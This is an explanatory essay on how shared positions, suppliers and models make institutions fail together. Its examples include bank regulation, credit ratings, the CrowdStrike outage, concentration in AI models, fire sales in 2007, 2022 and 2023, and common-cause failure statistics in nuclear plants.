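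In 2014 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, extended the criticism to worldwide rules. She argued that harmonisation had encouraged banks in different countries to adopt similar strategies, so an error in the rules would do damage everywhere. She proposed letting countries depart from the Basel standards, as long as other members reviewed the departures and monitored the results.

Supervisors reply that common standards prevent a race to the laxest rules. If each country set its own minimum, one could attract business by requiring less capital, and banks elsewhere would press their governments to match it. The 1988 agreement was partly meant to prevent this kind of competition. Such a race would also produce little useful variety, since banks would become alike in having too little capital.

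It is also unclear how uniform the rules have made banks. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks used their own models to assess credit risk. The differences were large enough that a bank with a 10% capital ratio could have reported one as low as 8% or as high as 12%. The committee saw this as a problem and in 2017 agreed to limit how far a bank's own model could reduce its capital requirement. The limit makes the ratios easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but it also removes some of the variety that Romano wanted to protect.

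Institutions can also adopt the same method without a common rule. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls August 2007, when investment funds running the same computer-driven strategies unwound them at the same time. Insurers and pension funds, which the Basel rules did not cover, also bought highly rated mortgage securities before the 2007–08 crisis. Risk weights may have made banks more willing to buy these securities, but they cannot explain why insurers and pension funds bought them.

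### Relying on the same supplier

Those buyers relied on the same ratings. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated most of the securities. An investor could not easily examine the thousands of mortgages behind each security, and had little reason to repeat work that a specialist had already done. But the agencies' models gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in US house prices. An investor could therefore spread its money across ten issuers and still depend on the assumption that such a fall was unlikely.

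The American government's inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. This is very clear evidence of a shared error, although the ratings were only one influence on buyers, many of whom also wanted the slightly higher returns. Official rules increased the dependence on ratings by using them to set risk weights, so a rating that was too high misled investors about the risk and also reduced the capital that banks held against it.

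A shared supplier can also make institutions fail within minutes. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) notes that each machine that had already installed it needed manual repair, and gives the outage as an example of what can happen when a critical service has very few suppliers.

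Customers had good reasons to let CrowdStrike's software update itself and to give it deep access to their computers. Security software is more useful if it updates quickly, because attackers constantly change their methods, and it needs deep access to catch an intruder. Some customers had stayed one version behind on the main program as a precaution, but this didn't help because the faulty file was a different kind of update that CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once.

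Institutions that use different suppliers may still rely on the same mathematics. Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi, and helps keep hackers out of cars and electricity grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Most organisations rightly use one of a few well-known methods. These have survived years of attempts to break them, so a company that invented its own would almost certainly be less safe. But a flaw in a popular method affects everyone who uses it.

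On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, which makes them a clear example of what Reason called a latent condition. Neither comparing suppliers nor inspecting a single bank's computers would have revealed them.

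The two companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how many systems depend on them. Three American agencies likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The announcement therefore establishes a widely shared weakness, but no joint failure has occurred.

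The remedy will create another shared position. The US government wants organisations to move faster to its post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The newly found weaknesses do not affect these standards, but if the wider move succeeds, much of the internet will depend on them. Martin reports that Anthropic had published separate research earlier the same week on a theoretical quantum attack against the standards.

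### Using the same AI models

Banks now have reasons to rely on the same AI models too. Only a few companies can afford to develop an advanced model, and a bank that refuses to use one may fall behind its competitors. If many banks use the same model or data source, one flaw or corrupted update could make them all go wrong together, according to a report by Cecchetti and colleagues for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches over the financial system as a whole. Traditional stress tests would not capture this risk well, because they track what banks owe one another.

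Cecchetti and colleagues regard the problem as older than AI. Risk managers have long learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems have more than half the market. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of herding worse. Similar models contribute to four of the five sources of systemic risk on their list, including common exposures and a lack of substitutes. This is their judgement of where the risks lie, and they do not estimate how large any of them are.

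Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to measure how alike AI-driven investors are, using 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024. In their model, each investor's estimate of an asset's value contains one error common to all the investors and another that is the investor's own. The measure of likeness runs from 0, for no common error, to 1, for identical estimates, and Meng and Chen put it at about 0.60. If the two kinds of error vary equally, 36% of the variance in each investor's error is shared. By the formula for the effective number of judges, any number of such investors would then be worth fewer than three independent ones.

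The estimate depends on indirect evidence. Meng and Chen infer partly from converging holdings that about 70% of institutions use AI, but holdings could also converge because more managers follow the same stock market index. In a further test, AI-driven investors' returns were hardly more spread out in periods of stress than in calm ones, while other investors' returns were about 40% more spread out. This is consistent with AI-driven investors making the same errors in good times and bad. Meng and Chen acknowledge, though, that the holdings data are quarterly and the sample contains few crises.

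Supervisors could end up relying on the same models as the banks. Danielsson argues that public authorities generally cannot build advanced AI themselves, so they must buy it from the banks' suppliers or use less capable models that anyone can download. The downloadable models offer only limited independence, because their developers train them on much the same data. A supervisor is supposed to notice dangers that no single bank can see. If its model has the same blind spot as the banks' models, the supervisor will miss the same dangers as the banks and may take their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong. Danielsson argues this without data on how often it happens. He names one exception, the Bank of Korea, which runs its own system on a Korean model.

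## How a shared position turns a modest loss into a general one

When ten banks hold the same asset and its price falls by 1%, all ten lose a little money and usually none of them fails. But if the loss leaves each bank with more debt than it or its lenders will accept, the quickest remedy is to sell assets and repay some of the debt. As Crockett warned, widespread selling pushes the price down further, and everyone who still holds the asset loses again.

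### Selling to repay debt

Take a bank with assets of 100. It has borrowed 95, and the other 5 is its capital, also called *equity*. Its *leverage*, which is assets divided by equity, is 20.

If the price of its assets falls by 1%, the bank has assets of 99, the same debt of 95, and equity of 4. Its leverage is now almost 25. To get back to 20 it can hold assets of only 80, so it must sell 19 and use the money to repay debt. In general, a bank that wants to restore leverage of L has to sell L − 1 for every 1 it loses.

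Suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%. If one bank sells alone, its 19 units lower the price by 0.19%, and it loses about 0.15 on the 80 it still holds. If ten identical banks sell, their 190 units lower the price by 1.9%. Each bank then loses about 1.5, which is more than it lost from the original fall in price, and its equity falls to about 2.5.

It has also pushed their leverage up to about 32, higher than before they sold, so they have to sell again:

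| Equity of each bank | One bank sells alone | Ten banks sell |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| After the 1% fall | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| After one round of selling | 3.85 | 2.48 |
| After two rounds | 3.83 | 1.05 |
| After three rounds | 3.82 | 0.48 |
| When the selling stops | 3.82 | 0.36 |

By the end, each of the ten banks has sold almost nine-tenths of its assets, and a 1% fall in the price has become a fall of nearly 10%.

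Whether losses grow or die out depends on how much further loss each unit of loss causes:

further loss = N × (L − 1) × d × H

N is the number of banks selling, d is the effect of one unit sold on the price, and H is the amount each bank still holds. In the first round with ten banks, the product N × L × d × H is 10 × 19 × 0.0001 × 80, or 1.52, so the losses grow. With one bank, the product is 0.15, and the losses soon fade. If the ten banks had started with equity of 10 instead of 5, the product would have been 0.81, and they would have kept about 6.5 of the 10. If five of the ten had held an unrelated asset, the product would have been 0.76, and those five would have lost nothing. An examiner can find L and H in a bank's own accounts, but N depends on what other banks hold.

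The example leaves out buyers, who appear once the price is low enough. But as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992, the firms best able to judge an asset are often those that already own it, and they may be selling too. Instead of selling, a bank could also ask its owners for more money or wait. But its lenders may not let it wait. A lender who holds the asset as security can demand more security as soon as the price drops (a margin call). A bank that expects others to sell also has a good reason to sell first.

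### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Some American hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for large investors, use computer models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds more to bet against. If the market falls, the bets against shares gain roughly what the other shares lose, so the managers expect market swings to have little effect on their returns. On 7 and 8 August 2007, the American stock market rose, and many of these funds suffered their largest losses to date.

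Because funds keep their trades secret, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a fund that follows a simple published rule. Each day the fund buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The rule makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse, as they often do. It loses money when the same shares keep moving in the same direction, for instance because somebody is selling a large portfolio over several days.

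The rule had also become less profitable as more money went into such strategies. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to match the returns of 1998, counting its purchases and its bets against shares together. The last column below shows the result with that much borrowing:

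| August 2007 | Basic strategy | With leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday evening the leveraged fund had lost more than a quarter of its money. It would have finished the week only 1.72% down if it had kept its positions the same size throughout. But a fund that cut its positions on Wednesday or Thursday made its losses permanent and missed much of Friday's recovery. Khandani and Lo call such cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

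The recovery is their best evidence that forced selling caused the losses. Bad news about the companies would have kept prices down, whereas prices that move only because someone has to sell tend to come back. They infer that someone hurriedly sold one or more large portfolios, perhaps because the owner had lost money on mortgages and shares were the easiest thing to sell. Other funds had searched the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software, so they held many of the same shares. As a result, they also lost money and sold shares.

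Khandani and Lo also tested the rule on data from August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing after losses on bonds. The turmoil had little effect on the rule's results. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms held both bonds and this kind of share portfolio, and that the share strategies used less money and less borrowing.

A year later Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of about 805 million trades to look for the selling itself. They ranked 1,500 American companies on five measures popular with such funds, including how cheap a share was relative to the company's accounts and how much its price had recently risen. If funds were selling portfolios built on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares that ranked very high or very low, and it was. In early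 August the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between shares, compared with less than 5% at any time before July.

The records also suggest that the selling began before the worst losses, with a burst of about 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

Buyers seem to have withdrawn as well. Some traders make their living by buying from people in a hurry to sell, and a version of the rule that traded every five minutes gives a rough idea of their profits. This version lost money from 6 August and did worst on the 8th. Khandani and Lo think that some of these traders, who had no duty to keep buying, cut back that day. They might have done very well if they had stayed. Someone who took up the daily version's positions on the 8th and held them for five days would have made 8.2%, even without extra borrowing.

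This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the firms has seen who sold first or why. Khandani and Lo suggest that several nervous managers may instead have separately decided to borrow less that month, without knowing how many others owned the same shares. In either case, the losses spread because the firms held the same shares.

### British pension funds in September 2022

The evidence from Britain is much stronger, because regulators had records of nearly every trade.

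When interest rates fall, a company pension scheme that has promised fixed pensions decades ahead must set aside more money today to meet the same promises. Long-dated British government bonds, called gilts, help offset this risk because their prices rise when rates fall. *Liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds use borrowed money to let schemes buy more gilts than they could pay for outright. In early September 2022 these funds held about £300 billion in assets, and their leverage was a little below 2, about a tenth of the leverage in the ten-bank example.

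On 23 September the government announced a budget that alarmed investors. Interest rates on gilts rose sharply, which means their prices fell. Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the next few days in a letter to Parliament. By Monday evening, market reports implied that LDI funds might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts very soon, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several managers expected their funds to be worth less than nothing. The banks that had lent to those funds would then probably have sold the gilts they held as security, pushing prices down further.

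On Wednesday the Bank of England offered to buy long-dated gilts, and the interest rate on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank was ready to buy up to £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in its first six operations. Cunliffe attributed the low total partly to the credibility of the offer.

*Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) estimates that forced sales by LDI funds, as distinct from the budget, caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices. It compares gilts that were due for repayment at nearly the same time, within the same hour of trading. The budget should have affected such gilts equally, but LDI funds owned far more of some than of others. At the worst point, the selling made the gilts that LDI funds favoured 6.87% cheaper, and this gap had closed by the end of October. The estimate assumes that the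 matched gilts would otherwise have moved together, which seems reasonable for bonds so alike. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) also found that firms with more borrowing and derivatives before the crisis sold more gilts during it.

The pension schemes were not short of money. Higher interest rates reduced the value of their promises, often by more than they reduced the value of their assets, so some schemes may have ended up better off. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses a small example to explain why their funds had to sell anyway. A scheme with £100 puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so its equity is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but the lenders have no claim on it, and the trustees may need days to approve a transfer.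 If the scheme had instead spent its whole £100 on gilts and borrowed only £50 to buy the rest, it would have had £120 of gilts against £50 of debt after the same fall, and no reason to sell.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Funds that pooled money from many schemes, and so needed many sets of trustees to act, sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than single-scheme funds. Life insurers held similar assets but kept the debt on their own books, and they came under much less strain. Hedge funds had made money as gilt prices fell and could have bought, but Pinter and colleagues found signs that some waited for prices to bottom out.

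### American banks in March 2023

Between March 2022 and March 2023 the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to about 4.6%. Banks across the country held mortgages and government bonds that paid the old, low rates, and these fell in value. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value. The total loss was about $2.2 trillion, roughly as much as all the banks' capital, and even a more cautious method put it above $1 trillion. Much of the loss did not appear in the banks' accounts, because accounting rules let them record many loans and bonds at their original value.

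On 8 March Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and planned to raise new capital. Barr, who was the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reported in *Bank Oversight* (2023) that depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and that the bank failed on 10 March. Signature Bank in New York failed the same weekend.

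About 500 other banks had larger losses than Silicon Valley Bank, relative to their size. But deposits above the government insurance limit funded 78% of its assets, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Jiang and colleagues use a model to show why this reliance matters even for a bank whose assets are easy to sell.

Suppose a bank's assets have fallen to 92 and it owes depositors 95. It pays depositors less than the market rate, which saves it an amount worth 5 over the years if they all stay. The bank is therefore worth 92 + 5 − 95, or 2. If 60 of its deposits are uninsured and leave at once, the saving on the remaining 35 is worth only about 1.8, so the bank is worth −1.2 and fails. If only 20 were uninsured and left, the bank would survive, worth about 1. When 60 are uninsured, each uninsured depositor does best by doing what they expect the others to do. The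 loss on the assets makes a run possible, but the model does not determine when one will happen.

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) found from payments data that 22 banks suffered runs, driven by a small number of large depositors. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2024) reported that the heavy outflows lasted only two days and stopped on 14 March. Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not, and the banks that did were disproportionately publicly traded. In a 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues suggest that public signals helped depositors act together.

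The shared loss in March 2023 spread mainly through depositors' fears and only a little through the selling loop. The surviving banks met withdrawals by borrowing and by paying more for deposits rather than selling securities. The authorities made this easier by guaranteeing every deposit at the two failed banks and by lending against safe bonds at face value, so a bank short of cash did not have to sell at a loss.

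Silicon Valley Bank is a poor example of a sound institution. Its supervisors had decided in 2022 that it was not "well managed", and in its April review the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed both the bank's leaders and its own supervision. The twenty banks that survived runs are stronger evidence of shared fragility.

### Losses that pass through debts

The funds of August 2007 could cause one another losses without owing one another anything. Losses can also spread through debts. In 2000 Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale modelled banks in four regions that keep deposits with one another in case one region runs short of cash. If each bank has deposits with only one neighbour, a shortage in one region can bring down the neighbouring bank, then the next, and so on. If every bank instead has deposits with every other, each takes a small part of the loss and all may survive.

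Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that this advantage disappears when the loss is large enough. Suppose ten banks each have equity of 5, and one fails without repaying what it owes the others. The table gives the number of further failures:

| Unpaid debt | Each bank owes only the next | Every bank owes all the others | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
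| 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 54 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In the first column, the first creditor loses 18, absorbs 5 and passes on 13. The next passes on 8 and the one after that passes on 3, which the fourth can absorb. In the second column, nine banks share the loss equally, so none fails until the loss exceeds their combined equity of 45, at which point they all do. Separate groups do worse with a medium loss but contain a very large one, although the failed group's depositors bear more of it. Frey and Hledik's simulations showed a similar pattern, in which either a few banks failed or nearly all did.

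Debts pass on a loss that somebody has already made, and each bank's equity absorbs part of it on the way, whereas forced sales add new losses. In the ten-bank example, the original fall cost the banks 10 in total and their selling cost them another 36, some of which would become profit for whoever bought cheaply. A complete map of who owes money to whom would help a supervisor foresee a crisis that spreads through debts, but a supervisor relying on it could entirely miss one that spreads through forced sales.

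### Correlation in calm years and in bad ones

A supervisor could instead measure how closely banks' results have moved together in the past. In calm years this gives too low a figure.

Suppose each bank's yearly result is the sum of a shared part, such as the state of the economy, and a part of its own. The correlation between two banks is the variance of the shared part divided by the total variance. If the standard deviation is 1 for the shared part and 2 for each bank's own part, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In a crisis, the standard deviation of the shared part might rise to 4. The correlation would then be 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, even though neither bank has changed what it holds.

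In 2002, Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon studied the links between national stock markets during the crash of 1987 and the Mexican and Asian crises of the 1990s. After correcting for the wider price swings during crises, they found almost no increase in the underlying links. This helps economists judge whether crises create new links, but it offers supervisors little reassurance, because banks still have to survive the full losses.

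Forced sales can also link the prices of assets that have nothing in common except their owners. If Khandani and Lo are right about August 2007, losses on mortgages moved the prices of unrelated shares because the same firm held both. Data from years without forced sales would not show this link.

Quiet years can mislead people about the size of shocks too. Before September 2022, the largest one-day rise in the 30-year gilt rate since 2000 was 0.29 percentage points. Safety tests had allowed for a sudden rise of up to one percentage point, which must have looked generous. Cunliffe reports that the rate actually rose 1.6 points in a few days. Khandani and Lo quote the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who in August 2007 spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe.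 The bank had far more likely measured its standard deviation in years when no crowd was selling.

### The one-factor model and mortgage securities

Lenders often estimate joint defaults with a model that Oldrich Vasicek developed in 1987. Each borrower has a score for the year:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the common factor, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cutoff c, which the lender sets to give the right average default rate. For a rate of 5%, c is −1.645. The correlation between two borrowers' scores is ρ. The correlation between their defaults, which is r in the joint-failure formula, is lower. When ρ is 0.2, r is only about 0.06.

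In a very large pool of loans, individual luck averages out, and the share that defaults depends only on M:

default rate = Φ((c − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable is below x. With an average default rate of 5%, this gives:

| ρ | Ordinary year (M = 0) | Bad year (M = −2) | Terrible year (M = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 11% | 16% |
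| 0.2 | 3.3% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 75% |

The most correlated pool has the fewest defaults in an ordinary year, so an investor who had seen only ordinary years would think it the safest of the four.

This mistake was expensive in mortgage securities. The highly rated ones were the senior slices of a mortgage pool, which lost money only after defaults had wiped out the slices below them. Suppose the average default rate is 5% and a senior slice is safe unless more than 30% of the loans default. In the model, the chance of that many defaults is about one in five million a year when ρ is 0.05, and about one in 230 when ρ is 0.2.

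In 2000 David Li, then at a risk-analysis company, published a related bell-curve method for the timing of defaults, known as the Gaussian copula. It became popular with banks and rating agencies partly because they could use a single correlation in place of separate ones for thousands of pairs of loans. But the banks and agencies had to estimate that correlation largely from recent years, and American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. Local slumps had happened at different times, so loans in Florida and loans in Nevada looked like nearly independent risks.

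Banks then made matters worse by pooling the lower slices of many securities and dividing the payments again. In the one-factor model, two large pools with the same average default rate and the same ρ have the same default rate every year, because the loans' individual risks average out and only M is left. Matching slices of such pools fail in the same years, so owning a hundred of these slices spreads the risk no better than owning one. Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed in 2009 that small errors in the assumed default rate or correlation led to very large errors in the estimated risk of these repackaged securities.

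The model can describe a housing crash if someone enters a high enough ρ, so most of the blame belongs to the people who chose the inputs. But in the model, nothing the borrowers or lenders do can change M, and better data would not have fixed that flaw. In the real housing market, lenders seized and sold the homes of people who had defaulted, which lowered the prices of nearby homes and led to more defaults.

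## Redundant equipment and common causes of failure

Before 2007, lenders had almost no record of American house prices falling everywhere at once, so they had to guess how many mortgages would fail together. Engineers who estimate joint failures in nuclear power stations have more evidence. Pumps, valves and generators break down fairly often, staff take the broken ones apart to find out why, and Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of the results for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

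A plant usually has two or more of each important pump or generator, even where one would be enough. Engineers call this redundancy and rely on it within the levels of defence in depth. It works very well against breakdowns that affect one machine at a time.

### What counts as a common-cause failure

*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observes that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy, yet engineers had no standard definition of them. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, set out the four conditions that an event must meet to enter the NRC's database:

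- Two or more components fail or deteriorate in the same system at the same plant.
- They do so close enough together to put the system's job in doubt.
- A single cause lies behind the failures, and something exposes the whole group of components to it.
- The cause is not the failure of some other piece of equipment.

The last condition excludes, for example, two pumps that stop because the switchboard feeding both has failed. Analysts can find that link on the plant's drawings and model it directly, but they need failure statistics for links the drawings don't show.

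A *coupling factor* is anything that exposes several components to the same cause of failure. Common ones are the same design, manufacturer, maintenance routine, operating staff, location or environment. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from NRC guidance in which maintenance staff do not properly seal a pump's control cabinet, a steam leak later fills the room, and the humid air makes the pump fail. A second pump in that room would probably have kept working if its cabinet had been sealed, but if the same crew had serviced it just as carelessly, both pumps would have failed. The steam would then have been the cause of the failures, and the shared room and crew would have been the coupling factors.

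Components that are likely to fail from the same cause form a *common-cause component group*. Usually these are duplicates within one system, such as a plant's emergency diesel generators. Analysts have to judge which components belong in a group. Under the guidance in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), they generally group emergency generators from different manufacturers together, because the same people maintain them in similar surroundings. They generally leave out a backup generator of a very different type, even though the same crew may maintain it. The NRC accepts that grouping the emergency generators can overstate the risk of joint failure and that leaving out the backup generator can understate it.

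### The beta-factor model

The simplest model allows only two possibilities: a component fails alone, or a shared cause makes the whole group fail. If Q is the chance that a given component fails when needed, and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Suppose a plant has three diesel generators, any one of which could power its safety systems, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in a million. If β, the share of each generator's failures that come from a cause common to all three, is 5%, shared causes alone make them all fail in 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The chance of three separate breakdowns at once adds less than one in a million to this.

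| Number of generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,997 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A fourth identical generator would reduce the chance of losing all power by less than 0.2%. Lowering β, the share of a generator's failures that come from a common cause, from 5% to 4% would reduce that chance by a fifth.

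For two components that rarely fail, β nearly equals the correlation r in the joint-failure formula, which is 0.0495 in this example. But a correlation between pairs does not determine how often a larger group fails together, as Babbs and Johnson found with their 1,000 borrowers. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. This makes the model easy to use when data are scarce, but it can greatly exaggerate the risk of joint failure in a large group.

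### The alpha-factor model

A shared cause may disable two generators and leave the third running. To allow for this, analysts count how many components failed in each event. In a group of m components,

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. Suppose the records for groups of three contain 196 failures of a single component, three of a pair and one of all three. Then α₁ is 98%, α₂ is 1.5% and α₃ is 0.5%, which is close to the NRC's average for all kinds of equipment.

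If any one of the three components is enough, the system fails with probability

α₃Q + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + (α₁Q)³

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables all three components. The middle term is the chance that a shared cause disables two and the other fails independently, and the last is the chance that all three fail independently. The middle term has a factor of 3/2 because there are three possible pairs, each with a ½α₂Q chance of failing from a shared cause. This version of the formula assumes that staff test the components in turn rather than all on the same day.

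Ma and Kvarfordt give measured values for electrically driven pumps that failed to start in American plants between 2006 and 2020. The records contain about 340 independent failures and four joint ones. For groups of three, they estimate α₂ at 0.55% and α₃ at 0.51%, so roughly one failure event in 200 disables all three pumps. If each pump failed 1% of the time, the formula would give a joint failure about once in 19,000 demands. That is much less often than for the generators with a β of 5%, but still about fifty times as often as if the pumps failed independently. Shared causes that disable all three pumps at once account for nearly 97% of the calculated joint failure probability.

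Four joint failures are not much to base an estimate on, so the analysts combine them with a *prior*, a starting estimate based on joint failures of every kind of equipment. For a pair of pumps, the prior is equivalent to having already seen 22.4 failures of one pump and 0.47 of both. The analysts then adjust the pump records, because some come from larger groups and some involve pumps that had deteriorated but not failed outright. The adjusted records add about 145 single failures and 1.35 double ones. The estimate of α₂ for a pair is therefore 1.82 double failures out of 169.1 in total, or 1.08%. The 90% range is wide, from 0.17% to 2.62%.

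### Which causes strike several components at once

When one pump fails at a plant, the NRC wants to know how close the plant came to losing the others. Plant owners objected that the ordinary alpha factors count every kind of cause, including those unrelated to the failure in question. In 2016, Andrew O'Connor and Ali Mosleh of the University of Maryland had published a general method for separating the causes. Researchers working for the NRC used it to develop estimates, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*.

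The *causal* alpha factor for a cause i uses only the failures due to that cause:

αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nᵢ

Here nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events in which cause i made exactly k components fail, and nᵢ is the total number of failure events due to cause i. The ordinary alpha factor is the sum of the causal factors, each weighted by its cause's share of all failure events.

| Cause | Prior, compared with the average for all causes | α₂ for a pair of pumps that fail to start |
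|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as debris, fire or heat | 2–3 times the average | 3.47% |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 40–80% higher | 1.52% |
| Human error or poor procedures | up to 25% lower | 1.94% |
| Faults inside the component, such as wear | about 50% lower | no higher than average |
| Other or unknown | about 80% lower | no higher than average |
| All causes | – | 1.07% |

Environmental causes link component failures most strongly. Debris in the cooling water can reach every intake on the same afternoon, whereas a bearing wears out inside one pump. The highest values that Ma and Kvarfordt report are for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris such as seagrass out of the cooling water. When extreme conditions clog the screens, about 15% of the events in a pair of screens affect both.

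Design faults cause the largest number of joint failures, though. Environmental causes rank first only among *complete* failures, in which every component in the group fails outright at about the same time.

Wishart and colleagues, who work for the industry research institute EPRI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, put the figure for extreme environmental conditions even higher, at 21.9% for a pair, about ten times the average for all causes. But they argue that such events do not belong in this kind of model, which treats failures as though they could happen on any day. A storm that fills the intakes with debris may also force the reactor to shut down, so the plant loses part of its cooling just when it needs it. Averaging that failure over the whole year understates the risk during storms and overstates it the rest of the time.

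Wishart and colleagues also doubt that the database classifies causes reliably. It allows only one cause per event, although the humid pump room event involved both a steam leak and a maintenance error. In one case, the coders attributed a joint failure to an installation error, but attributed each of the individual failures in it to a bad procedure. Events with an unknown cause seem especially unlikely to be joint failures, with two joint failures recorded against about 438 independent ones. Wishart and colleagues suspect this is because analysts spend more time finding the cause when several components have failed. They consider about a quarter of the causal estimates too uncertain to use because their error factors are above 20.

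EPRI's members include plant owners, who have an interest in how severely the NRC judges a failure. But the NRC's own researchers are also cautious. Ma and colleagues prefer a different improvement, which uses separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. The NRC generally advises its analysts against using the causal factors. The evidence that environmental causes are the most strongly shared is much better than the evidence for any particular percentage.

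### Fewer failures and less data

Joint failures have become much rarer in American plants:

| | 1997–2001 | 2002–2006 | 2007–2011 | 2012–2016 | 2017–2020 (four years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All joint failures | 164 | 106 | 78 | 44 | 13 |
| Per year | 32.8 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Complete failures | 25 | 23 | 14 | 5 | 2 |

The number of reactors fell by only about a tenth over the same years, so closures cannot explain a tenfold drop. Nearly a third of the joint failures from 2006 to 2020 were minor events in which settings had drifted outside their permitted limits, and Wishart and colleagues question whether these were failures at all. But complete failures fell just as steeply, from five a year to one every two years. The improvement is very likely real, although the counts alone do not show how much of it came from better maintenance, better design or changes in reporting.

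The improvement also leaves engineers with fewer failures from which to estimate the rate. Two complete failures in four years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every sixteen years to almost two a year. The estimates become even less certain when analysts divide the events by type of equipment, way of failing and cause.

For example, between 2006 and 2020 there were about 32 independent failures in which a pump started but stopped within an hour, and no joint ones. The estimate of α₂ for a pair is still 0.85%, because the prior adds the equivalent of 0.47 double failures. An estimate above zero is sensible, since 32 failures are far too few to rule out a joint failure rate of 1%. But the 90% range is 0.002% to 3.3%, and its top is about 1,400 times its bottom.

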